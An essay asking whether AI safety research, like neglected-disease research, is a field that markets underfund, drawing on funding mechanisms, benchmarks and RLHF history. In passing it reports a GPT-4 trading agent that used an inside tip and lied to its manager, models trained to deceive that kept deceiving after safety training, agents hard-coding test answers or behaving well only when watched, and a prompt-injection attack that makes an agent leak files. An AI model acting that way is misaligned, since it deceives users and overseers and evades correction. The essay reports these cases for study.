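# Whether AI safety is a market-failure field like neglected-disease research

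## The question and the economics needed to answer it

AI safety work is research, testing, security and policy work aimed at preventing serious harm from AI systems. It includes running experiments to learn why a model ignores an instruction, trying to break a model's safeguards before criminals do, protecting the model from theft, and drafting rules for governments. Its funders are governments, philanthropic foundations, and developers, meaning the companies that train the most capable general AI models (such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google).

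Who will pay for AI safety research depends on what kind of good safety is. Drug companies do little research on diseases of the poor because the patients cannot pay, so governments and foundations fund it instead. AI safety might need the same outside funding, or it might be more like car brakes, which manufacturers develop at their own expense because customers would not buy a car without them.

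### Two claims about who will pay

People who liken AI safety to neglected-disease research start from the worst harms. Research that lowers the chance of a catastrophe lowers it for everybody, including those who paid nothing, so each potential funder has a reason to wait for someone else to pay. States have the same incentive as firms. A government that slows its own industry for safety takes the economic loss itself but shares the benefit with its rivals. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) describe this trade-off for countries in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of the evidence that over 100 experts helped to prepare, and expect it to be sharpest where a government believes that others are not taking comparable measures. On this view, firms and states will both underfund safety unless the incentives change.

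The opposing claim is that safety is an input to a product that customers want. A bank will not give its correspondence to a model that leaks secrets, so a developer that stops the leaks sells more. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, told Kahn (2025) in *Anthropic is all in on ‘AI safety’*, a magazine profile of the company: "Businesses value trust and reliability." Amodei has a commercial interest in saying this, and Kahn attributes Anthropic's success with businesses largely to its models' better performance at tasks such as coding. But the claim requires only that safer models bring in enough extra revenue to cover the cost of making them safer, even if safety isn't the main reason customers buy them.

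Both claims can be true at once. The first compares spending with what the work is worth to everyone, and the second compares it with what the work is worth to the developer. A company could spend a billion dollars a year on safety for sound commercial reasons and still spend far too little from the point of view of people who never buy its products. "Safety" also covers very different kinds of work, only some of which customers would notice, so the two sides really disagree only when they are talking about the same piece of work.

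### Public goods, externalities and spillovers

A good is rival if one person's use leaves less for others, and excludable if its owner can keep out people who have not paid. A public good is neither rival nor excludable. Suppose a university group publishes a method for detecting when a model is deceiving its testers. A developer in California can apply the method without using it up, and once the paper is online nobody can stop a developer in Hangzhou from applying it.

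Small changes in the facts alter the classification. If a developer discovers the same method and keeps it secret, the method is still non-rival but excludable, and the developer can hope to profit from it. An expert tester's time is rival and excludable, even if the tester's published findings are a public good. So it makes little sense to ask whether AI safety as a whole is a public good.

The reason that markets undersupply public goods is a matter of addition. Let v₁, v₂, … vₙ stand for what the detection method is worth to each of n developers, and c for the cost of producing it. Since all of them can use the same method, it is worth producing whenever

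v₁ + v₂ + … + vₙ > c.

A developer acting alone, however, pays only if the method's value to it exceeds the cost, v₁ > c. If the method costs $10 million and is worth $3 million to each of five developers, its total value to them is $15 million, but no single developer will finance it. Including the method's value to the public would widen the gap between its total value and its value to any one developer. If one of the five is so large that the method is worth $12 million to it, that developer will pay the full cost and the other four will use the result for free. Public goods are therefore sometimes funded privately, depending on how much the largest beneficiary stands to gain.

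An externality is a cost or benefit that falls on people outside a transaction. Bengio and colleagues give the example of AI systems used to make intimate images of people without their consent. The developer and the user both benefit from their transaction, while the victim, who had no part in it, suffers psychological and social harm. The product's price doesn't reflect that harm, so neither the developer nor the user has a commercial reason to reduce it.

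Many AI failures are not externalities in this sense. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) describes a travel agency whose chatbot gives a customer unqualified legal advice about cancelling a booking. The mistake hurts the reputation of the agency that bought the model, so the agency has reason to pay for a model that makes this mistake less often.

A spillover is the part of a research result's value that goes to people other than those who paid for it. One occurs in Tsoy's theoretical model, where a single provider trains an AI model that several competing firms use, so safety training makes it safer for all of them. The provider recovers some of that value through higher fees, but never all of it, because each firm bargains over its own fee. Suppose the training would cost $600,000 and save ten travel agencies $100,000 each, and the provider could recover half of the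 savings. It would spend $600,000 to earn $500,000, so it does not do the training, even though the agencies would save $1 million in total. Tsoy calls this a collective-action problem because the firms would together be willing to pay for the extra safety, but do not pay enough when they bargain separately.

The three terms overlap. A spillover is a beneficial externality that comes from research, and a public good is the extreme case, in which the producer cannot charge anybody. Spillovers vary with the type of research. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025), an analysis of insurance for frontier AI, starts from the standard argument for public research grants, that primary research usually produces large spillovers and needs funding upfront. This argument applies to AI safety research to the extent that it is primary research rather than refinement of methods developers already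 use. The paper concludes that we should strongly suspect exploratory work is undersupplied, and that public grants remain essential for it. This is a presumption based on the nature of the work, and nobody has measured the shortfall.

### Small, underfunded, or failed by the market

A field's size alone does not show whether it needs outside money, although arguments for outside funding of AI safety often begin with how few people work on it or how little is spent on it. Smallpox research is a small field because the disease has been eradicated. A young field may be small because it had no methods worth funding until recently, and it may grow without outside help. Size is also hard to measure, because estimates of AI safety spending can differ severalfold depending on whether they count only research or also testing, security and policy.

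Calling a field underfunded means claiming that the next million dollars spent there would do more than a million dollars' worth of good. Supporting that claim requires an estimate of the benefit, and informed people's estimates differ enormously when the harms are rare and severe.

A field can be underfunded in this sense without a market failure, which occurs when buyers and sellers acting in their own interest produce less of something than its benefits to everyone would justify. For example, a developer's managers might underestimate how much customers would pay for a more reliable product, and so underfund reliability. A competitor that judges customers better will correct the mistake and keep the profit. Or every developer might want to hire more safety researchers than universities have trained. More money would then mostly raise salaries for a few years, until supply catches up. In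 a market failure, nobody can profit by fixing the shortage, so it persists however well informed and well staffed the companies become.

The inference can also fail in the other direction. A public weather forecast is close to a textbook public good, and no private firm could easily charge everyone who benefits from it, but taxpayers already finance it. A funder who has found a market failure still has to check whether someone has already filled the gap.

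These distinctions matter because the remedies differ. A field that is merely young needs time or a little early funding. If companies have misjudged demand, better information may be enough. A market failure calls for funding from outside the market, or a law that changes what companies gain and lose, for as long as the failure lasts.

### What evidence there is that the market fails

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists market failures as one of four kinds of difficulty in managing AI risks, alongside gaps in scientific understanding, developers' private knowledge of their own systems, and slow or poorly coordinated institutions. Bengio and colleagues write that the market "may create a mismatch" between companies' incentives to spend on reducing risk and what would be best for society. They argue that private actors have less incentive to invest in safety when harms are diffuse,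 delayed or hard to trace, and that many potential harms from AI fall on third parties. They add that firms which invest heavily in reducing risk may lose ground to firms that put speed first, for instance when a developer delays a release for further testing and loses customers to a less cautious competitor.

They cite a textbook on environmental policy, a review of the economics of tobacco regulation and a paper on short-termism in the financial crisis to support the point about incentives. The works they cite on competition include several mathematical models of an idealised race between developers. All of this evidence is relevant, but it rests on analogy and theory. The analogy with pollution fits the victims of fake intimate images rather well, but it fits badly where the harm falls on a paying customer who can switch to another company.

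There is little direct evidence about AI companies. Bengio and colleagues report that several leading developers have voluntarily adopted common safety measures, but that there is "limited evidence on their long-term effectiveness". They also report that 12 companies published or updated plans in 2025 for managing the risks of more capable models. These plans show that developers take some action without being legally required to, but not how much they spend or how that compares with what the risks would justify.

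The first edition of the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, 2025) stated more directly that "direct studies of safety investment in the AI market are currently lacking". It argued instead from the structure of the market. Training a leading model is expensive (an estimated $40 million for GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 model), but answering one more query costs a few cents, so the leading company can serve a huge market cheaply and the runner-up is at a severe disadvantage. Studies of other industries with high fixed costs, low running costs and strong competition have found a tendency to underinvest in safety. Some early airlines with thin margins, for example, cut corners on safety procedures to keep fares down. Bengio also noted that a developer that releases risky models can lose its reputation and its users' trust, which over the long run may be a stronger incentive than the pressure of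 the race.

Tsoy's model, published in October 2026, bears on that exchange, though only as theory. In it, competition between the firms that buy access to an AI model generally pushes them to invest more in safety than would maximise the industry's joint profit, while the AI model's provider may invest too little. This gives mixed support to the claim that competition erodes safety. Tsoy deals with everyday errors that become less frequent as developers collect more training data, and leaves out catastrophic risks, on which the comparison with neglected diseases mainly rests.

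The market-failure claim is a reasonable prediction with support from other industries, but it remains largely unmeasured for AI. Treating it as an established fact about the whole field would be a mistake, and dismissing it because some developers advertise their safety work would be equally wrong.

### Three pieces of work and what depends on the answer

Three examples differ enough to show where each claim holds.

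*Agents that stay within their instructions.* An agent is an AI system that carries out multi-step tasks, such as editing files or acting on websites, with little human oversight. The work here is training agents to do only what their instructions allow. Kate Jensen, who heads Anthropic's business in the Americas, described the customer's interest to Kahn with a question: "Does the model do what you asked it to do?"

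*Independent testing before release.* Outside testers examine a new model for dangerous abilities and weak safeguards before the public can use it. They need time and direct access to the model and the developer's internal test results. Bengio observed in 2025 that developers typically have no strong incentive to grant these.

If governments signed an international agreement to limit how they train or use advanced AI, each would need a way to verify that the others were complying, for instance by inspecting data centres. Governments are the only natural customers for verification methods, and they would want proven methods before they signed. The methods would therefore have to be developed before there was an agreement to create demand for them.

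For each of these, the answer determines whether philanthropy can expect to remain a leading funder or will become a minor one. If developers need the work for their products, their spending on it will grow with their sales, and foundations will soon supply a small part of the total whatever they do. A grant may then only crowd out developer spending, replacing money the developer would have spent on the same work. If the benefits go to people whom nobody can charge, industry growth alone will not fund the work, and philanthropy will stay important until a government takes over the funding or a law creates a paying customer.

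A funder who sees a market failure where there is none subsidizes a rich company. It is worse to rely on industry to pay for work that no company needs, because the funder may not find out that nobody did it until after the harm has happened.

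## Why research on diseases of the poor goes unfunded, and who pays instead

A drug that would save many lives can still be a bad investment for the company that could develop it.

A company could develop a drug for $150 million, and 5 million patients a year would take it. After the cost of making and delivering each treatment, the company keeps $1, because the patients and their health ministries can afford no more. Over ten years of sales it earns

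5 million × $1 × 10 = $50 million,

a third of what the research cost. But if each treatment is worth $100 in illness and death avoided, the same ten years of treatments are worth

5 million × $100 × 10 = $5 billion,

or 33 times the development cost. The company would lose $100 million on a project that is worth billions to its patients, so it does not start.

Real projects are usually harder to justify than this one. Devpolicy Blog's *A not-for-profit medicine development model to address global health inequities* (2026) reports that bringing a medicine to market takes 10 to 15 years and costs more than $1 billion, with high failure rates at every stage.

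A patent does not solve the problem, because it keeps competitors out for some years and lets the company charge as much as buyers can pay, but does not make them able to pay more. The $1 margin already assumes no competitors; without a patent, rivals would copy the drug and push the margin towards zero. To break even in ten years, the company needs to earn $3 a treatment. If only one patient in ten could afford that, it would sell 500,000 treatments a year and earn $15 million over the ten years, less than it would at the $1 margin. Doubling the life of the patent at the $1 margin would bring in $100 million, which is still too little, and half of it would arrive more than a decade after the launch.

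Sometimes patients cannot even get a drug that already exists. In the late 1990s doctors still treated sleeping sickness, a parasitic disease that is almost always fatal without treatment, with an arsenic-based drug that killed roughly one patient in 20. The manufacturer of a safer drug had stopped making it in 1995 because it earned no profit (Anderson 2026, *Funders Float 'Natural Selection' For Non-Profit Neglected Disease Drug Developers*).

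### Poverty, spillovers and buyers who bargain too well

The imaginary company's only obstacle is that its patients have little money. It can easily charge for its tablets, which are rival and excludable like any ordinary product. The case is a market failure only if a poor patient's health is worth more than the patient can pay for it, as nearly everyone believes. An economist who measured benefits purely by what people can pay might even conclude that the drug should not be developed.

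Jerome Kim, who heads the International Vaccine Institute, gave the example of a schistosomiasis vaccine in Radio Generation's *Philanthropy drives push for affordable vaccines targeting neglected diseases*. People catch schistosomiasis from contaminated water, and the vaccine took decades to reach human trials. Kim said no big Western company wants to make it because none expects it to earn enough to justify the work.

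Spillovers are a separate obstacle that also affects research for rich patients. Any laboratory can use a published discovery about a parasite, and a vaccinated child is less likely to infect the neighbours, who pay nothing for the benefit. Patents limit the copying of finished products but do little to protect discoveries that are many steps from a product.

The remaining obstacle is that a large buyer, even one with plenty of money, can push the price down after the research is done. Suppose an aid agency is willing to pay a margin of $5 for each treatment in the example. Ten years of sales would then earn $250 million, and the research would be worth doing. But once the company has spent its $150 million, the agency can offer a margin of only 50 cents. Refusing would not bring the research money back, so the company accepts. A company that foresees this hold-up problem, as economists call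 it, never starts the research.

In an August 2026 essay, the Center for Global Development (CGD), a think tank, lists this kind of bargaining as one of four common reasons why markets supply too little innovation, along with spillovers, easy copying and political pressure on prices. Its example is Covid-19. The capacity to make three billion vaccine courses a year was worth an estimated $5,800 per course to the world, but buyers paid between $6 and $40. Those buyers included rich governments, so poverty cannot explain the whole gap.

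A funder needs to know which obstacle is holding back research, because a research grant does not stop a buyer from cutting the price later, and a guaranteed price does little when nobody understands the disease's biology.

### How many drugs reached the market

In a classic 2002 study in *The Lancet*, Patrice Trouiller and colleagues found that 16 of the 1,393 drugs with a new active ingredient that came to market between 1975 and 1999, or about 1.1%, were for tropical diseases or tuberculosis.

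According to a more recent count from Devpolicy Blog, the US drug regulator has approved more than 1,000 new drugs of this kind since 2008, and 13 of them (at most 1.3%) were for neglected diseases, malaria or tuberculosis. The small difference between the two counts means little, because they use different lists of diseases and the later one covers only the US regulator. But there is no sign that the market has corrected itself.

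The treatments themselves have progressed more. Policy Cures Research's *2023 Neglected Disease G FINDER report executive summary* (2024) found that the number of products in development for neglected diseases had grown by 55% since 2015 and the share in clinical trials had risen from 40% to 56%. Cases of sleeping sickness have fallen by 98% since 1999, according to a World Health Organization (WHO) statement in allAfrica's *Progress Against Neglected Tropical Diseases Requires Sustained Action* (2026). Non-profit organisations that barely existed in the period Trouiller studied now lead much of the development.

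### Product development partnerships

A product development partnership is a non-profit that runs drug projects with donated money and help from companies. Funders set up about a dozen around the turn of the century. One is the Drugs for Neglected Diseases initiative (DNDi), which has no laboratory of its own.

Swissinfo's *Swiss non-profit drugmakers team up as funding shrinks* describes how DNDi found a new treatment for sleeping sickness. In 2005 DNDi began to search the stock of potential drug molecules held by Sanofi, a French drug company. It found fexinidazole, which a company that later merged with Sanofi had discovered in 1978. DNDi ran the clinical trials. Sanofi then obtained approval for the drug, manufactured it and, from 2018, donated it to the WHO for distribution. DNDi and Sanofi have since developed acoziborole, which cures the disease with a single dose of tablets. The Democratic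 Republic of the Congo registered it in June 2026.

In the imaginary example, a partnership's donors would pay the $150 million, and a manufacturer could then supply the drug at a $1 margin without a loss. This is push funding, which pays for research effort in advance. The donors choose the projects and lose their money if a drug fails in trials. Partnerships keep costs down by starting from molecules that companies have already found but see no profit in developing.

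Companies take part largely for their reputations. One incentive is the Access to Medicine Index, which ranks the 20 largest drug companies on their efforts for poorer countries. Many institutional investors follow it. Laurent Fraisse, DNDi's research director, told Swissinfo that companies can gain credit by donating existing drugs instead of looking for new ones. The foundation that compiles the index replied that donations do not make up for missing research.

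Company support for neglected-disease research is shrinking. A company that does this research for its reputation can stop without losing customers. Company spending fell from $824 million in 2018 to $623 million in 2024, and the Drugs for Neglected Diseases initiative (DNDi) now has five company partners, down from 15 in 2015.

### The pneumococcal commitment

Under pull funding, the funder promises money for a result and pays only after it is delivered. One form is the advance market commitment, a binding promise, made before a product exists, to buy or subsidise it if it meets a set standard.

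The best-known example subsidised vaccines against pneumococcus, a bacterium that causes pneumonia and some forms of meningitis and was killing up to a million children under five each year. Chris Snyder, an economist who helped design it, discussed it in Statecraft's *How to Shape a Market*. Italy, the United Kingdom, Canada, Russia and Norway contributed $1.45 billion, and the Gates Foundation $50 million. The fund added to what Gavi, an international partnership that buys vaccines for poor countries, paid for each dose. The vaccine's price was $7 a dose.

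Any company could earn the subsidy if its vaccine met a published specification. According to Works in Progress' *How to start an advance market commitment* (2024), the specification had a dozen or so requirements, including safety and effectiveness in children under five. The vaccine also had to work against the strains common in poor countries. The donors would pay nothing if no company succeeded, but they could not go back on the agreed subsidy if one did, which dealt with the hold-up problem. The designers intended the subsidy to last only until production had grown enough that poor countries could pay the cost of making an extra dose.

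By 2011 Pfizer and GlaxoSmithKline had vaccines that met the specification and had signed supply contracts. CGD reports that by 2020 the vaccines had reached more than 150 million children and saved an estimated 700,000 lives. Snyder says poor countries reached the same coverage as rich ones in about five years, whereas earlier vaccines had sometimes taken 20 years.

It is harder to say how much of this the commitment itself achieved. Snyder concedes that companies would probably have developed the improved vaccine anyway, because rich countries were a lucrative market, where the previous version sold for $180 per three-dose course. Gavi also spent $3.3 billion of its own, bringing the total to nearly $5 billion, which should achieve something under any design. Snyder's best evidence is that the pneumococcal vaccine spread about five years faster than the rotavirus vaccine, on which Gavi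 spent a similar amount without an advance market commitment. This is encouraging, but it compares only two vaccines.

Critics also objected to the price and the lack of competition. A dose of polio vaccine costs about 50 cents, so some people asked whether $7 was a good use of aid. The offer was open to everyone, but only two companies had suitable vaccines in late trials. One had not designed its production for low costs, which in Snyder's view left a single viable supplier. A funder with only one viable supplier has little protection against overpaying.

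The choice of disease also limits what we can learn from the experiment. Economists had first thought of malaria, which killed far more people, but a malaria vaccine was much harder to develop. Snyder explains that even if a commitment had doubled the chance of success from 10% to 20%, the chance of failure would still have been 80%. The sponsors preferred a pilot that was likely to succeed. The pilot is therefore reasonable evidence that a purchase promise can speed up the supply of a nearly finished product, but very little evidence that it can produce something nobody yet knows how to make. This limitation would matter for any use of pull funding in AI safety.

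### Governments are the largest payer

Spending on neglected-disease research and development totaled $4.17 billion in 2023, according to the annual G-FINDER survey, reported in Impact Global Health's *Smart Decisions* (2025). Governments paid 63% of it, philanthropy about 22% ($929 million), and companies about 15%. The government share was the lowest on record, mostly because of cuts by the United States, and the deepest aid cuts came later. Total funding fell by nearly $97 million in 2024, its third yearly fall in a row, according to PATH's *Health R&D financing in Africa* (2026). The US government then made deep and abrupt cuts to the health aid it gives directly to other countries (Human Rights Watch, *Donor Nation Cuts to Global Health Financing Affect Millions*, 2026), and Britain is reducing its aid budget to 0.3% of national income by 2027. DNDi cut its own research spending by 23%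 in 2025.

Even at their record low, governments paid almost three times as much as philanthropy, so a market failure does not by itself make philanthropy the dominant funder. A disease stays neglected only if the market fails and governments don't make up for it. The title of a paper by Trouiller and colleagues calls the problem "a deficient market and a public-health policy failure".

Philanthropy's importance also varies within the field, which the 22% average doesn't show. The Gates Foundation provided about 3% of the pneumococcal fund, but Anderson describes it as by far the largest backer of the product development partnerships.

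Governments pay only partly out of generosity. Devex's *90% of rich countries' global health R&D goes to domestic institutions* reports that most global health research money ends up in high-income countries, so a government can use the same grant to support its own scientists and help patients in poor countries. HIV/AIDS, malaria and tuberculosis received 80% of the money for specific diseases in 2023, and two of those three also affect many people in rich countries. Trachoma, an eye infection that can cause blindness, received nothing. Peter Beyer, deputy head of another Geneva partnership, told Swissinfo that parliamentarians now want to know how the money will benefit their own population.

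Governments can also withdraw their support. At the World Health Summit in Berlin, a senior German research official called the partnerships "an amazingly good deal" but warned that funders could no longer promise to sustain them.

Funding to buy finished products is also falling short. The Global Fund, which pays to treat and prevent HIV/AIDS, tuberculosis and malaria, sought $18 billion for 2026–2028. By January 2026 donors had pledged $11.85 billion, according to Human Rights Watch, including $4.6 billion from the United States, down from $6 billion. Such cuts can also discourage research, because a developer has less reason to finish a drug if the main buyer may not have the money for it.

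### Four questions to ask of any field

The neglected-disease case suggests four questions that a funder can put to any piece of work.

*Is there a buyer who can pay?* The answer can change. Impact Global Health found that private development of dengue drugs has risen rapidly, which it attributes to a warming climate bringing the disease closer to rich countries. The buyer need not be the person who benefits, as Gavi's purchases for poor countries show. If a buyer is willing to pay enough, a donor's money may only replace money a company would have spent.

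A drug company can charge for tablets because it can withhold them from people who do not pay. Carbon removal is harder to sell, even to rich customers, because everyone gets the better climate whether or not they pay. Frontier, a commitment led by the payments company Stripe, has promised $1.8 billion for carbon removal. One of its founders admits in Works in Progress that it risks being "a bridge to nowhere" unless governments create a lasting market.

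*Do the people at risk have political power?* During the Covid-19 pandemic, the US government guaranteed orders for 900 million vaccine doses because its voters were in danger. People with sleeping sickness do not vote in the countries that finance most of the research. If the people at risk can influence a government with money, public funding is likely to come eventually, and philanthropy may be most useful before then. People without that influence may need a donor for decades.

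The donors to the pneumococcal commitment could describe the vaccine they wanted and leave companies to work out how to make it. Works in Progress adds that an ordinary contract is simpler if the funder already knows who will make the product. A funder can't describe a discovery that nobody has imagined yet, so it has to pay for the research in advance and accept that some of it will fail.

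## Sorting safety work by who benefits and who can be charged

A funder has to put these questions to each kind of AI safety work separately, because the answers differ so much.

### Eight kinds of work

Delaney, Guest and Williams (2024), in *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*, divided technical safety research into 11 approaches. They asked whether each approach would improve a developer's reputation, help the developer comply with regulation or make its models more useful. Most of the table below draws on their judgements. They did not assess model security or treaty verification, so those two rows rest on reasoning about who would use the results.

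| Kind of work | Who benefits | Possible buyer | Can non-payers be kept out? | When the benefit comes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction-following | Users, and anyone a mistake would hurt | Business customers, through the price of the model | Yes, from the trained model | At once |
| Resistance to misuse | Mostly potential victims, who may not be customers | Developers, for their reputation or to obey a law | No | Whenever someone attempts misuse |
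| Model security (preventing theft of the model) | The developer, and potential victims of the thief | Developers | Yes for the developer's own protection, no for the public's | As soon as the model exists |
| Interpretability (reading a model's internal workings) | Developers and regulators, later the public | Developers, and customers who must explain their decisions | Only while the method stays secret | Partly now, mostly in some years |
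| Dangerous-capability testing | The public, governments, the developer | Developers and governments | Yes from the testing service, no from a public warning | Before release |
| Independent audit | Customers, investors, insurers, the public | Developers, insurers, governments | Yes, if the report is confidential | At each release |
| Alignment research for systems not yet built | Everyone who will live with those systems | Hardly anyone today | No, once published | Years ahead, if the systems arrive |
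| Treaty verification | The people of all the countries involved | Governments | Yes from the equipment, no from a safer world | After an agreement, which may never come |

Training agents to stay within their instructions belongs in the first row, because the customer who pays for a better-behaved agent gets most of the benefit. In Tsoy's model, a company that further trains a purchased AI model on its own data gets all the benefit of that training, since it helps no competitor.

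Misuse is different because the customer who causes the harm wants the safeguard gone and would pay more for a model without it. Developers still have reasons to resist misuse, such as avoiding scandal, but they can learn little from ordinary customers' spending about how much resistance would be enough. An exception is misuse in which the customer is the victim. For example, an attacker can hide instructions in a web page that make an agent send him its owner's files, and the owner will gladly pay for an agent that ignores those instructions.

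A developer that has spent hundreds of millions of dollars training a model has a reason to pay for model security, because it does not want a rival to get the model for free. But a thief could also use the model to attack people who have no connection with the developer, and the developer's own losses would not include theirs. The developer may therefore pay for enough security to stop a competitor but not a foreign intelligence service.

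The commercial benefit of interpretability is indirect. Delaney and colleagues thought that most customers would hardly notice progress in it, but that it could help a developer recruit engineers, build better models and satisfy laws that require explanations of automated decisions.

Independent testing before release falls into two rows of the table, dangerous-capability testing and audit. The buyer is the developer, who would like the model to pass. Delaney and colleagues warn that developers may design tests that look rigorous but are easy to pass. Hiring outside testers solves only part of this problem, since testers who want to be hired again have a reason to be lenient, as some financial auditors have been. The market failure therefore differs from that of neglected diseases, which lack a buyer with money, because the developer can pay but may want a lenient test. An insurer that had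 to pay for accidents would want a more accurate test, which is one attraction of the compulsory catastrophe cover that *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* discusses.

Delaney and colleagues named three approaches to safety research that they expected to progress slowly without outside money, and much of this work concerns future systems. In the first, researchers build small models with a deliberate fault, such as a habit of deceiving, to see whether safety training removes it. Developers might avoid this because it could alarm the public, and because a company that knows how its product can fail is easier to sue for negligence. The second is the study of accidents that arise when several AI systems interact, where it may be unclear whose system was to blame. The third is the search for ways to build AI that are safer from the start, which have little commercial appeal while present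 methods keep improving. Delaney and colleagues made these predictions about what would be profitable in September 2024, and noted that Anthropic's researchers had pioneered the first approach anyway.

Treaty verification has rich potential buyers but no demand yet, so it is more like a vaccine for a disease that has not broken out than a drug for patients who cannot pay.

### How human feedback became a product

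Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model on people's ratings of its answers, is the best example of safety research that found a market.

*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) came from researchers at OpenAI, then a non-profit, and Google's laboratory DeepMind. They wanted to train systems for tasks whose goal nobody could write down as a formula. A robot trained on a badly written formula may earn points without doing what anyone wanted, and the researchers linked this difficulty to wider concerns about AI systems whose objectives differ from human values. Safety was not their only motive, since they also hoped to make the training technique useful for many more tasks.

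In their experiments a person watched two clips of a simulated robot or a video game, each one or two seconds long, and picked the better one. A second model, the reward model, learned to predict these choices by giving each clip a score. If the scores are R₁ and R₂, the predicted probability that a person prefers the first clip is

e^R₁ / (e^R₁ + e^R₂).

If one clip scores one point higher than another, people should prefer it about 73% of the time. A simulated robot trained to earn high scores, and people compared clips of its new attempts. It learned to do a backflip with about an hour of human feedback.

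The basic idea was several years old. Christiano and colleagues made it practical for much harder tasks, because people had to judge less than 1% of what the system did.

Five years later, *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu et al., 2022) applied the method to OpenAI's language model GPT-3. Forty contractors wrote sample answers and ranked answers written by the model. Many of the questions came from OpenAI's customers. The researchers trained a reward model on the rankings, then trained the language model to write answers that the reward model scored highly.

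The contractors preferred answers from a trained model with 1.3 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) to answers from the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. When both models had 175 billion, they preferred the trained one 85% of the time. In tasks such as summarising a text, the trained models made up information in 21% of answers, compared with 41% for the original GPT-3. The training harmed performance on some standard language tests, an effect that Ouyang and colleagues call an "alignment tax", but they greatly reduced it by mixing in some of the original kind of training.

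These results explain why the method sold. Customers benefited from the first answer, could see the improvement and gave up little for it. A small model that people prefer to a large one is also cheaper to run. OpenAI had published the method, so it could not charge other developers for using it, but it could charge customers for access to the model it had trained. Rivals could also charge for access to models they trained this way, and RLHF became standard practice.

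This history shows that a safety idea can become an ordinary product cost within about five years. A foundation that had planned to fund this work for decades would have misjudged how long it needed support. The history is much weaker evidence that the market would have paid for the 2017 research, which a non-profit and a laboratory inside a very profitable company carried out before there was a chatbot to sell.

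It is also one case, and people discuss it because it succeeded. Even here, the improvement was uneven, since the trained models produced about 25% fewer toxic answers when asked to be respectful but did not improve significantly on tests of social bias. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that they aligned the model with the preferences of a particular group, mostly their contractors and themselves, and people outside the transaction had no say.

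Related ideas have not sold in the same way. In a method called debate, two AI systems criticise each other's arguments so that a person can judge work too difficult to check alone. Delaney and colleagues put debate in the same category as RLHF but called it speculative and mostly not ready for use. They expected companies to concentrate on techniques that pay off sooner. Debate is meant for systems that outperform their human judges, so a customer whose chatbot writes emails does not need it yet.

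### Will developers pay because unsafe agents do not sell?

The commercial argument for safety work is stronger for agents than for chatbots, because an agent acts before anybody has checked its work. Suppose an agent saves a company $5 on every invoice it handles, but pays the wrong supplier once in 200 invoices, at a cost of $2,000 each time. These errors cost an average of $10 an invoice, so the company does not use the agent. If better training reduces the error rate to one in 1,000, the average cost falls to $2 and the company gains $3 an invoice, and the developer can charge for part of that gain.

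On this argument, poor alignment limits sales, and the incentive to fix it should grow as customers hand over more valuable tasks. Delaney and colleagues similarly argue that reliability in unfamiliar situations would let companies sell AI for higher-stakes uses, and that honesty could open markets in medicine and finance.

Critics reply that customers pay to have the faults they can see fixed. Microsoft's Bing chatbot threatened some users when it launched, which Microsoft could hardly ignore. Delaney and colleagues also describe a 2023 experiment in which GPT-4 acted as a stock trader in a simulation and was told to make money legally. It traded on an inside tip and then gave its manager a false explanation, so a real manager would have seen only a profit and a plausible reason for it.

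Training on ratings could make such faults harder to find, because raters reward answers that look right. In another cited experiment, researchers deliberately trained models to deceive, and the models generally stayed deceptive after safety training. This shows that a hidden fault can survive the usual safety training, but it doesn't show how often such a fault would arise by accident.

Developers may also prefer not to investigate whether their products cause harm. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (2025) argues that commercial incentives can keep companies from thoroughly studying or publicising findings that would reduce sales or invite regulation. It points to lawsuits against Character.ai, a chatbot company, over products that allegedly encouraged self-harm among teenagers. A chatbot that holds users' attention for hours may sell well, and any harm it does to them may go unnoticed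 until someone investigates.

Defenders of the commercial argument can answer that customers often discover hidden faults. A coding agent might pass a customer's tests by writing the expected answers into the program, but the customer would notice once the program failed on a case that was not in the tests. A business that runs an agent a million times will encounter a one-in-10,000 fault about a hundred times. A developer that wants to keep such customers has good reason to find the faults first, and it can use lie detection and interpretability to do so.

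This is a good answer for faults that cause repeated, traceable losses to paying customers. It does little for a fault that first becomes obvious in a disaster, or for a system that behaves well whenever it is likely to be observed. It also doesn't help when someone other than the customer bears the loss. Volkswagen sold cars that polluted less in official tests than on the road, and its customers had no easy way to notice and little reason to check.

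So the market will probably pay to stop agents from overstepping their instructions in everyday work. Testing whether an agent obeys only because someone is watching is closer to research on future systems, even if the same team does both.

### Whether safety comes with capability

Hidden faults would matter less if they faded as models became more capable, because developers already spend heavily on capability. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) examined this using benchmarks, which are standard sets of questions or tasks for scoring models.

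They first combined 12 benchmarks of general ability, covering subjects such as mathematics and medicine, into one capability score for each of 26 chat models. They then checked whether the models that ranked high on capability also ranked high on safety benchmarks. A correlation of 100% would mean the two rankings were identical, and a negative correlation would mean more capable models tended to do worse on safety. For comparison, the general-ability benchmarks had an average correlation of 67.5% with one another.

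About half of the safety benchmarks largely tracked capability. The correlation with capability was 82% for a test of ethical knowledge, 81% for one of common misconceptions, and 79% for one of how well a chatbot's answers match human preferences, which researchers often used to measure alignment. Correlations were low for several tests of bias and for tests of resistance to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get round a model's safeguards. The correlation was −67% for a test of flattery, where a model repeats the answer its user seems to want.

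"Safetywashing" means presenting a gain in capability as a gain in safety. If a safety property improves whenever models become more capable, developers will produce it without a funder's grant, and Ren and colleagues advise researchers to work on problems that more capable models won't solve. However, a property that doesn't improve with capability doesn't necessarily need a grant. Jailbreak resistance did not improve with capability in their data, but a developer embarrassed by jailbreaks may still pay for it.

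A negative correlation between capability and safety scores can have different causes. More capable models scored worse on a test of knowledge useful for biological weapons because they knew more. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) makes the same point with GPT-5, which one might judge less safe than GPT-2 because only GPT-5 can help design a weapon. Flattery is more troubling for the commercial argument because some customers like it.

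The models in that study are now more than two years old, and later work on agents complicates its result. In *Safety, or Just Capability?*, Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) ran four agent-safety benchmarks on up to 22 models from 2024 and 2025. One of them, R-Judge, asks a model to decide whether records of an agent's actions are unsafe. When they gave equal weight to success on safe and unsafe records, the scores' correlation with general knowledge was 0.71, where 1 is a perfect match. When they counted only how often a model correctly passed a harmless record, the correlation was 0.16. R-Judge can therefore look like a capability test or not, depending on how it is scored.

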